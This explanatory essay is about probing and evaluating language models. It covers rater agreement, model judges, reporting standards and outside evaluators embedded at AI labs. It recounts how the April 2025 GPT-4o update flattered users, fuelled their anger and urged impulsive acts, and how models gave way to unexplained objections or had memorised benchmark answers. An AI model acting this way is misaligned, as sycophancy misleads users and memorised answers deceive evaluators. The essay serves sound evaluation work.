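On problems reworded for a particular kind of programmer, the students agreed 40% of the time and kappa was −0.17, based on only 24 overlapping judgements. Some students admitted skimming the longer answers. The model judges agreed on all of these items, but the researchers had chosen the items partly for that agreement, so it isn't evidence that the judges were right. Across the main experiment, without that selection, the model judges agreed 78% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. One of the models being compared often won most of the comparisons, which lowers kappa just as rare behaviour does.

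Those students were judging on behalf of someone else, but experts judging work in their own field can also disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Chance agreement between two options is about 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.06.

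Counting only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence seems to have raised agreement more than discussion did. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, no better than before it. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but that rise rests on about 70 comparisons at each stage, so it could easily be chance.

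Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Selecting clear cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but the 77% is how often two experts agree on those cases, not on a typical pair of proposals.

One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. That figure is right, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them. More time might have helped, though people who test a model on launch day are often just as rushed.

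Other expert panels have agreed better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which AI system had produced them, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.57. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots respond to physical risks, two experts reached a kappa of at least 0.97 on every question. Those questions were narrow, such as whether a response had identified the source of the risk and chosen a suitable next action. This probably explains much of the higher agreement, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

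Raters should show similarly high agreement on "Does the last reply say that 1900 was a leap year?", but probably not on "Was the model sycophantic?" However, if a model replies "I'll defer to you on this", it has given in to the user without saying anything false about 1900, and two raters who follow the rule for the narrow question will both miss it.

### Why raters disagree

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between researchers, and a model, Fable 5, summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by their main cause. Since one model did all of the sorting, the shares are only rough:

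| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it | 5% |
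| Other | 19% |

Misreading is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. A rater who missed a correction in the last sentence of the model's reply only has to reread the reply. The tester should still keep the original labels, because kappa calculated from corrected labels no longer measures independent agreement.

If the criteria are unclear, rereading won't help. The tester has to say in the definition how to count hedged replies, then have the raters label fresh transcripts.

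Disagreements caused by gaps in expertise need a different solution. Suppose a user objects to a piece of code and the model changes it. A rater who can't program may call this caving, while a programmer sees that the objection was correct. More raters who can't program would only outvote the programmer. To judge a drug dose or a treaty clause, the tester needs a specialist or a reliable reference.

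Some disagreements remain even when everyone has read carefully and knows the facts. One rater may consider a hedge good manners, while another may think a model should never express doubt about a settled fact. The staff at Every disagreed in this way about Fable 5.1 as an editor. Discussion, or the arbitrator that some red-teaming projects use, can produce a single label, but that label hides the disagreement. It is more useful to report that the model clearly dropped its answer in 20% of runs and hedged in another 30%, and let readers apply their own standard.

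### What fixed categories leave out

Raters' written comments can reveal reasoning that their labels don't show. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm and say whether each was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The raters also left 5,372 optional comments.

Many of the raters' comments didn't fit the categories. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, and often did so even for images they hadn't rated as harmful. Some judged the prompt as well as the image, saying that the prompt was racist but the image was fine. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a harmless flaw, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. When an image contained nudity, raters seemed to pay less attention to stereotypes or violence. Two raters can therefore choose the same label for different reasons,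 or disagree on the label even when they notice the same thing.

These comments can't show how common each kind of reasoning was, because people commented on only about 17% of the images they rated and a third of the raters never commented. Wang and colleagues also report slightly lower agreement where comments expressed disgust or concern about suffering. That result is weak because they used GPT-4o to identify the comments' moral content, and it had performed poorly at this on a test set. The direct quotations are better evidence that the categories missed something.

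The leap-year raters could likewise have a comment box beside "gave way" and "stood firm". A rater might write that the model sounded sarcastic when it agreed, or that it gave the right answer but told the user to go with whatever they preferred. If several raters make the same remark, the tester has a reason to add a category.

### Whether agreement is a test of quality

Researchers who use codebook methods trust their results only if raters agree. They define their labels in advance, and at least two people apply them separately to a sample. If agreement is low, the researchers revise the definitions and try again before labelling the rest.

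McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2016 and 2018 at two conferences on how people use computers. About two thirds of the qualitative papers described some form of agreement, but only about one in nine reported a statistical measure of it. They recommend such a measure when the findings depend on how often something occurs, when several people divide up the labelling, or when others may want to repeat the work. They think it makes little sense when one researcher has spent years in a setting, or when the labels are only a step towards developing an idea. It is also unnecessary when the labelling needs hardly any interpretation.

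Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, go further. In *One size fits all?*, they criticise editors and reviewers who require measures of coding reliability in all thematic analysis. Their approach treats the researcher's perspective as a resource for interpreting the material, so they expect two people with different backgrounds to notice different things. High agreement might only mean that the two have learned to read the material in the same way. Wang and colleagues used this approach for their comments, without a codebook. That was sensible because a fixed list of categories could have repeated the limitation they were investigating.

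McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, examined 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found that researchers often combine a commitment to interpretation with expectations about coding and agreement. McDonald and Seberger warn against "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and would prefer that researchers trace how they reached their understanding.

The choice should depend on what the tester is claiming about the model. "It gives way to unexplained objections in 40% of runs" is a count, so Braun and Clarke's objections don't apply. If another rater would have counted 20%, readers need to know. The same goes for "usually caves" and "caves more than the last version", even if the tester reached them by intuition. Most claims that people repeat from a vibe check are of this kind.

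A tester might write that a model "treats disagreement as a sign that it has upset someone." This is an interpretation that connects several passages. A second tester might interpret the same replies as ordinary politeness, and kappa would not settle which interpretation is better. Guba's criteria are a better guide here. But if a tester says how often the model does this, they are counting, and kappa is useful again.

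A claim such as "the prose feels lifeless" can be a claim about how readers react. If six of ten panelists find the prose lifeless, that split is the information the tester wanted, and training the panelists to agree would destroy it.

### Models as second raters

Finding a second human rater for several hundred transcripts is expensive, so testers increasingly use a language model instead. Recent results vary a great deal. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 between the experts themselves. It did worse than the experts only on soundness. The correlation for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. Astra had also generated the ideas it was judging, but a general bias toward its own work would raise all its scores without improving the correlation.

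Baig and colleagues found much weaker performance. Of the 19 models they tested, the best, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of pairs, and most did little better than chance. Human researchers agreed fairly well on these pairs, so agreement among people does not guarantee that a model can reproduce their judgement. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems and may have varied more in quality, which would make them easier to rank.

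A judge's answers can also depend on irrelevant details. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the most affected model's stated probabilities by about 25 percentage points on average. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding that question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the pairs it affected, though there were only 18 such pairs.

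The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts, so results from a single prompt partly reflect that wording. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognised only 5% of the unsound proposals and all of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals and 74% of the sound ones.

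Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all take the same shortcut. During development, Kucuk and colleagues tried a prompt that produced a high reliability score, but the models using it gave 99% of quotations the middle score within their category. Earlier prompts had also told the models which category to use by default and roughly how common each one was. Removing those hints lowered the reliability score but made it more meaningful. Telling a judge that "this model tends to cave" would create the same problem in the leap-year test.

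Model judges also seem to have trouble with nuance. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain what teachers meant in interviews, then had both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained people rate the explanations. The two sets of ratings broadly agreed about which models did better, but often differed on individual passages, especially where the meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues conclude that a model judge is more useful for ruling out weak models than for replacing human raters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one might do better.

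Reviewers can save effort by checking only the cases on which two models disagree. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used this method to classify research papers. Two models from different developers reached a kappa of 0.70 to 0.91 on the labels behind its main findings. When the models disagreed about whether a paper belonged in the study, human reviewers sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This method can't catch mistakes that both models make, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

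For the leap-year test, a tester could first label about 100 transcripts by hand, including plenty in which the model gives way, and check a judge against them. Even with a good judge, most flags can be wrong when the behaviour is rare. In *EmbodiSafety*, GPT-5 was the judge closest to the experts overall, and in one part of the benchmark it wrongly passed only three of the 51 responses the experts had failed, or about 6%. Suppose a leap-year judge catches every case of giving way but wrongly flags 6% of the other transcripts. If the model gives way in 20 runs out of 1,000, the judge will flag those 20 and about 59 others, so someone will still have to read all 79 to find the roughly one quarter that are correct.

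## Recording and reporting a probing session

A claim that a model gave in on 20 of 1,000 runs is useful to readers only if they can see what the tester asked, which model answered and how the replies were judged. Developers have more of this information than anyone else but rarely publish much of it when they describe what a model is like to use.

### The "Impressions" section

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview goes further than most in reporting informal observations. People usually get a sense of a new model by talking to it and sharing its more striking outputs. Anthropic had decided not to release this model to the public, so it piloted a 20-page section called "Impressions", with observations from staff in a variety of roles. It asks readers to treat these observations as illustrative, and not as evidence for or against the formal tests. It adds that even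 confident statements in the section reflect a particular context and conversation partner, and might not hold elsewhere.

The part most relevant to the leap-year tester is among the worst documented. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal Slack discussions about itself and asked it to describe its own habits. According to the summary, the model is less likely than its predecessors to back down when someone disagrees, and users often called it the least sycophantic model they had worked with. Anthropic doesn't report how many users said this, what they disagreed with the model about, or whether the model was right. Different instances of the model gave consistent descriptions, but they presumably drew on the same discussions. Anthropic warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories.

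The reports from software engineers are also anonymous, but they are more useful because they describe the kind of work involved, so readers can at least tell which situations resemble their own. Early testers could leave the model alone with tasks lasting many hours. People who worked with it interactively saw less benefit, and some found it too slow. When something broke in a live system, the model often mistook correlation for causation.

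Other parts of the section are small experiments. Anthropic gave four models the full text of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and asked whether they endorsed it, sampling 25 replies per condition. Mythos Preview said yes in the first sentence of all 25 replies. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of replies and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. The 95% interval is 87% to 100% for Mythos Preview and 6% to 35% for Haiku 4.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic also ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between each model and a copy of itself. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's.

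These results are more than illustrative. The model answered yes all 25 times, which is good evidence of how it answers that question, though not of whether it would follow the constitution under pressure. Outsiders would still struggle to repeat the experiments exactly, because Anthropic prints excerpts instead of all the replies and doesn't explain how it sorted the 200 conversations by topic.

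Some comparisons in the section mix one-off tests with larger studies. Anthropic describes how several Claude models react when a user sends "hi" over and over. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became irritated and stopped replying, while Mythos Preview invented long stories with recurring animal characters. The account of Sonnet 3.5 comes from one-off testing, whereas Anthropic says it studied Mythos Preview "at scale" but doesn't give the number of conversations. More tests of Sonnet 3.5 might also have produced stories.

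The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the section because Claude Opus 4.6 had written it, not Mythos Preview. Many of the section's quotations come from a Slack bot, and Anthropic upgraded the bot's version of Mythos Preview at least once, so the remaining quotations may not all come from the same version. Logging the model version with every output would have made the mistake much less likely. The error also shows how hard it is to recognise a model by its style, even for people who work with it every day.

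Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has no "Impressions" section. The model's views on its constitution moved to the welfare assessment, and casual reports from staff who tried the model early appear in the alignment assessment, as some had for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the public, so its original reason for the section no longer applied. Staff impressions would still have been helpful on launch day, before outsiders had time to form their own.

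### Reporting checklists

Qualitative researchers already have checklists of what a report should contain. *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007) lists 32 items for studies based on interviews and focus groups. *Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research* (SRQR; O'Brien, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists 21 broader items that also suit other qualitative methods.

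Much of COREQ applies to probing with hardly any change. It covers the interviewer's experience and assumptions, the questions, repeat interviews, recordings, field notes, the number of people who coded the data, and cases that differ from the main pattern. A few items need translating:

- How many people refused to take part becomes how many runs ended in a refusal or an error.
- What participants knew about the interviewer becomes what the application had stored about the tester.
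- Who else was present becomes which tools and hidden instructions were active.

COREQ also includes returning transcripts to participants for correction. When the participant is a model, this has the same weakness as a member check.

COREQ has no separate item for funding or conflicts of interest, which is a serious gap for reviewers who depend on developers for early access. SRQR has an item for each. It also has items for the techniques a researcher used to make the work trustworthy, such as an audit trail, and for limits on how far the findings apply. SRQR would be the better choice for a tester who wanted to use just one, with COREQ's more specific questions about the interviewer added.

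Newer checklists cover language models, but mostly as research tools. COREQ+LLM extends COREQ to qualitative studies in which a model does part of the work, such as coding interview transcripts. GUIDE-LLM, a consensus checklist for behavioural and social science, covers a wider range of uses. The technical details such checklists require, including the model version, prompts and settings, are just as necessary when the model is the subject of the study.

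Items about checking the model's output apply differently when the model is the subject of the study. Researchers who use a model to code interviews need to explain how they caught and corrected its mistakes, because those mistakes contaminate the findings. But a tester studying a model must leave its mistakes uncorrected, since they are the findings. Many probing projects use models in both ways. In the automated welfare interviews with Mythos Preview, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the questions. A report on such a project needs the version, prompt and settings of both models, and evidence that the interviewer did what the researchers wanted.

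STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant for the tests developers describe in their system cards, starting with tests of chemical and biological risk. It covers how evaluators scored the answers, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance and how uncertain the results are. Those items suit the confirmatory stage of probing. It also has developers explain what results would have changed their conclusions, which would be useful from any tester whose conclusions rest on an impression of the model. Its items on comparing a model with human experts matter less for probing, since a tester can report how often a model gives way to objections without knowing how often people do.

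None of these checklists works well for a tester who writes each question after reading the last answer. An interview guide lists planned questions, and a benchmark report describes a fixed set. The order matters in a probing session because the tester may have written the eighth probe only because the seventh failed. The tester should therefore save the probes in order, with a brief note on why each one followed.

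### A minimum record

Nine items are enough for most probing sessions. Here is what the leap-year tester might write after following up the original hunch, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester and prior belief | Software reviewer with three years' experience of testing models. Had read complaints that morning about flattery in the previous model, and expected the new one to give way. |
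| Access and conflicts of interest | Ordinary paid account, then the developer's API. No early access and no payment. The developer did not see the report before publication. |
| Model version and settings | Exact dated version, with the dates of testing. In the API: no system prompt, default temperature, medium reasoning effort, tools off. In the chat application: memory off, system prompt unknown. |
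| All probes, including failures | Twelve exploratory conversations in the chat application, in three of which the model gave way. Then 50 new factual questions in the API, which a colleague wrote after the tester had registered the claim. The tester answered each correct reply with "That is wrong" in some runs and "Could you check that?" in others. |
| Number of runs | Two per question with each reply, or 200 in total. The tester chose this number in advance. The model's first answer was correct every time. |
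| Full transcripts | Public for the exploratory conversations and for 25 questions picked at random. Private for the other 25. |
| Rating rule | "Gave way" means that the last reply withdraws or rejects the correct answer. Hedges do not count. Both raters flagged 25 transcripts, one rater alone flagged six, and neither flagged 169 (kappa 0.88). |
| Contrary cases | The model kept its answer in all 20 runs in which the tester objected to arithmetic. |
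| Scope of the claim | This version, through the API, in short English conversations about facts. No claim about the chat application or about objections that come with reasons. |

Counting only the transcripts that both raters flagged, the model dropped its correct answer in 22 of the 100 runs with an objection and in three of the 100 with a neutral request. The difference is far too large to be chance, which supports the suspicion that the user's disagreement matters. The tester had predicted a rate of at least 30% with an objection. The observed rate is lower, but its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 31% even if every run is independent, so the result doesn't quite rule out the prediction. The tester can now replace the notebook entry "caves when you push back" with "drops a correct answer in about a fifth of runs when the user objects without giving a reason".

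The contrary cases are useful, but they don't prove that arithmetic is safe. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and the runs covered only ten questions. A reader who wants to use the model for bookkeeping can see from the record that its arithmetic is worth testing further.

A tester with only an hour won't fill in the whole table, and for a private decision that may be fine. Some items can wait, because anyone with the transcripts can rate them or count the contrary cases later. Others soon become impossible to recover. Testers struggle to remember accurately what they expected once they have seen the results. Probes that produced nothing interesting are the easiest to delete, and the developer may change the model or its system prompt overnight. At a minimum, the tester should write down what they expect before starting, note the model version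 and settings, and save every conversation.

The form could become a substitute for thinking, since a tester could fill in all nine rows and still have asked 50 poor questions. But the record lets readers see the questions and object to them, which they can't do with a one-line verdict or a medal.

### What testers can't publish

Some transcripts are dangerous to share. If a tester finds wording that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing that wording would help others do the same. The tester can instead publish the type of request, the number of attempts and the number of successes, and send the full transcript to the developer or a trusted reviewer.

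For a withheld file, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A reviewer who later gets the file can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has edited the file since the hash was published. This check can't show whether the tester interpreted the file correctly, or whether there were many other files that the tester didn't report.

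Privacy can also make a session hard to reproduce. The best probes often come from real work, which may involve a client's contract or a colleague's unfinished draft. Replacing names usually does little harm, but removing the prompt can make a transcript useless. In the "Impressions" section, Anthropic shows some of the Slack bot's replies with only short descriptions of the prompts, such as "a request for a koan", so readers can't repeat the requests. Testers who expect to publish can avoid some of these problems by first building an artificial version of the task and checking that the model responds to it in the same way.

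Publishing a harmless prompt also has a drawback, because the prompt may end up in the training data of later models. Willison's request for a pelican riding a bicycle is well known, and a developer could train a model to draw that picture well. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison says he would test for this by asking for other creatures on other vehicles. If a model draws a superb pelican on a bicycle but a terrible otter on a skateboard, it has probably been trained on the pelican prompt, whereas a model that draws both well has probably just become better at drawing.

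This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect large amounts of text from public websites, including reviews, transcripts and complaints about earlier models. Suppose the leap-year tester publishes all 50 questions with a note that a good model would keep its answers. A later model might learn to stand firm on those questions but still back down on a tax rule or a drug dose. The published results would still be good evidence about the old model, but the questions would be a weaker test of the new one.

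This is why the record in the table keeps half the questions private. The tester picked them at random, so both halves should be about equally difficult. If the next version gives way in 2% of runs on the published questions and 20% on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published questions or very similar ones. If the rate is 2% on both, the improvement is more likely to be real. Readers can't check half of the current results, though a colleague with access to the private questions could.

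Keeping prompts off the public web only partly protects them. Anthropic says that its web crawler follows websites' instructions about what it may collect and doesn't access password-protected pages, so a login would keep that crawler out. But a reader could still copy the questions somewhere else. Sending a question to a hosted model also puts it on the developer's servers, and the terms of service determine whether the developer may train on it.

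### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Confidentiality is hardest to handle when outsiders see what normally only a company's employees see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto its reports but can require narrow redactions, because some of the evidence could help malicious people or competitors.

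Anthropic had more control under an earlier arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked others.

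The newer terms had a large effect almost immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

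This is much better than silent removal, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement in the cases where independent judgements would be most valuable. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, just as a second rater is most useful for a hedged reply.

Redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had also assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and whether the stated reasons for them were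 convincing. It also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, a practice any tester with confidential access could copy.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay may be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that the company still has to fix. But developers now replace models so quickly that even a slightly delayed report could appear after most users have switched to a newer model.

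*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI has, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

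Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction may matter more than the redactions, because it applies even when the details are harmless. If the most troubling behaviour appears only in an unreleased model, the public report won't include it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Transluce plans to report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that is a useful template for the "access and conflicts of interest" row of a probing record.

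Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition could prevent mistakes based on a casual remark, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can use, though Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

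OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

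More access wouldn't solve the whole problem. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator can't certify that a company followed the right procedure if nobody has agreed on what it is.

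Cotra's argument is strong for claims that affect everyone, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. It is less of an obstacle to ordinary probing, where the tester can often choose an example that isn't confidential. If the leap-year tester had received early access under an agreement that let the developer remove transcripts, the record could include a line such as "The developer removed two of the 200 transcripts, and the model stood firm in both." Readers could then see that the removals hardly affected the rate. If the developer had removed 80 transcripts, or wouldn't let the tester give the number, readers would know to wait for someone with an ordinary account to repeat the test.

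## Comparison with benchmarks

Even a carefully recorded probing session can contradict a model's test scores, and someone then has to decide which to believe. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and later published a detailed account of how it made the wrong choice.

### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI reviewed the update in its usual four ways, with tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations, vibe checks and an A/B test. The datasets covered personality as well as maths and coding. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause.

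According to OpenAI, the model generally did well on the evaluation datasets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about a change in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the unease of a few testers and released the model.

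The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling it back that Sunday and finished about two days later. It now describes the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, relying on qualitative evidence if necessary. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the process.

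Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem, though in both accounts the testers noticed something and the company overruled them.

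Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. It was certainly a mistake in this case, but one case can't show that vibe checks should have a veto. The warning as OpenAI reported it, "felt slightly off", was so vague that it would have looked just as perceptive if users had complained that the model was cold or long-winded.

The value of such warnings depends heavily on how often they are false alarms, which nobody has published. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the 90 sound updates, they will raise 27 false alarms, and only 8 of their 35 warnings (23%) will be right. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the sound updates, 64% of their warnings will be right. OpenAI could work out its own figures by recording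 what testers say before each launch and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Either the vibe checks missed the problem in March, or they caught it and the company released that version anyway. It isn't clear from either account which happened.

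The case isn't strong evidence against fixed tests in general, either. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could have run something similar. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on the same kind of user ratings that had helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The sensible response to the testers' unease would have been a few days of targeted testing, which is much less harmful than either ignoring a warning or cancelling a release.

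### The same problems, reworded for a beginner

Scores and impressions can also differ because users don't write like benchmark authors. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by having language models reword programming problems for four invented users. They drew 100 problems from each of two sets of short exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. If only one of the two models being compared solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, language models acting as judges compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone.

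On MBPP+, rewording the prompts raised GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B from 3% to 77% for the beginner and lowered it from 91% to 58% for the advanced developer. Neutral paraphrases hardly changed the beginner's figure, but a change of one to three words, such as replacing "Write a function" with "Write a simple function", raised it to 16%. GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers that go straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. A beginner who wants an explanation will therefore be disappointed by GPT-5.1 unless the prompt includes a request for one, which a bare exercise does not.

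A pass/fail score would have shown almost none of this. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie if both models solved it, 94% of the beginner's comparisons using the original wording were ties. The effect also depends on which models are compared. For the beginner, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-14B 54% of the time with either wording.

The main limitation is that all three judges were models, including the two being compared. With only the third judge, the beginner's figure was still 72%, so any bias of the two models towards their own answers explains little of the change. When a different model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, the figure was only 40%. That is far above the 4% for the original wording, but it would leave GPT-OSS-20B as the better choice for the beginner.

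The judges also knew the beginner only from a short description, and may have rewarded answers for matching it in ways a real student wouldn't notice. The small human check of these prompts was too inconclusive to rule that out. The experiment is good evidence that a user's wording can change which model these judges prefer, but finding out which model beginners prefer would require testing with real beginners.

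### What a score covers

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading if a benchmark doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. Mollick's example in One Useful Thing is MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark with questions about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and the place named in the title of a 1979 live album by Cheap Trick. He has no idea what we learn about a model from a right answer. It presumably gives some indication of the breadth of the model's memory, but that is little help to someone choosing a customer service assistant.

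Benchmarks based on real work look more convincing. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding ability. Epoch AI describes it as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in 2024.

Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious faults in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and 59.4% had flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so they rejected valid fixes that used any other name. Because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for models, the 59.4%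 doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

An expert who read one of the rejected fixes would have a good chance of seeing that it worked, because someone probing a model can question the standard as well as the answer. But one person sees very few answers, from whatever tasks they happen to try.

Launch-day verdicts on models contradict one another partly because which model is better or cheaper depends on the task. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports that users variously called GPT-5.5 better, worse, cheaper and more expensive than GPT-5.4 after GPT-5.5 came out. Luu then built three small tests, spending about 15 seconds on each typing instructions to a coding agent. GPT-5.4 did better and cost much less on a test that involved speeding up some code. GPT-5.5 was substantially better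 at writing a program to play a board game.

Larger benchmarks don't fully solve this. Luu points out that on most of the roughly 100 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the best models either succeed in every run or fail in every run. The small group of remaining tasks determines the ranking, and swapping a few of them could reverse it.

### Contamination and gaming

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of these had hidden tests that required a setting the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting in training, from the software's release notes.

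OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after every reply. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. This automated probing exposed a weakness that was not visible in the benchmark's scores.

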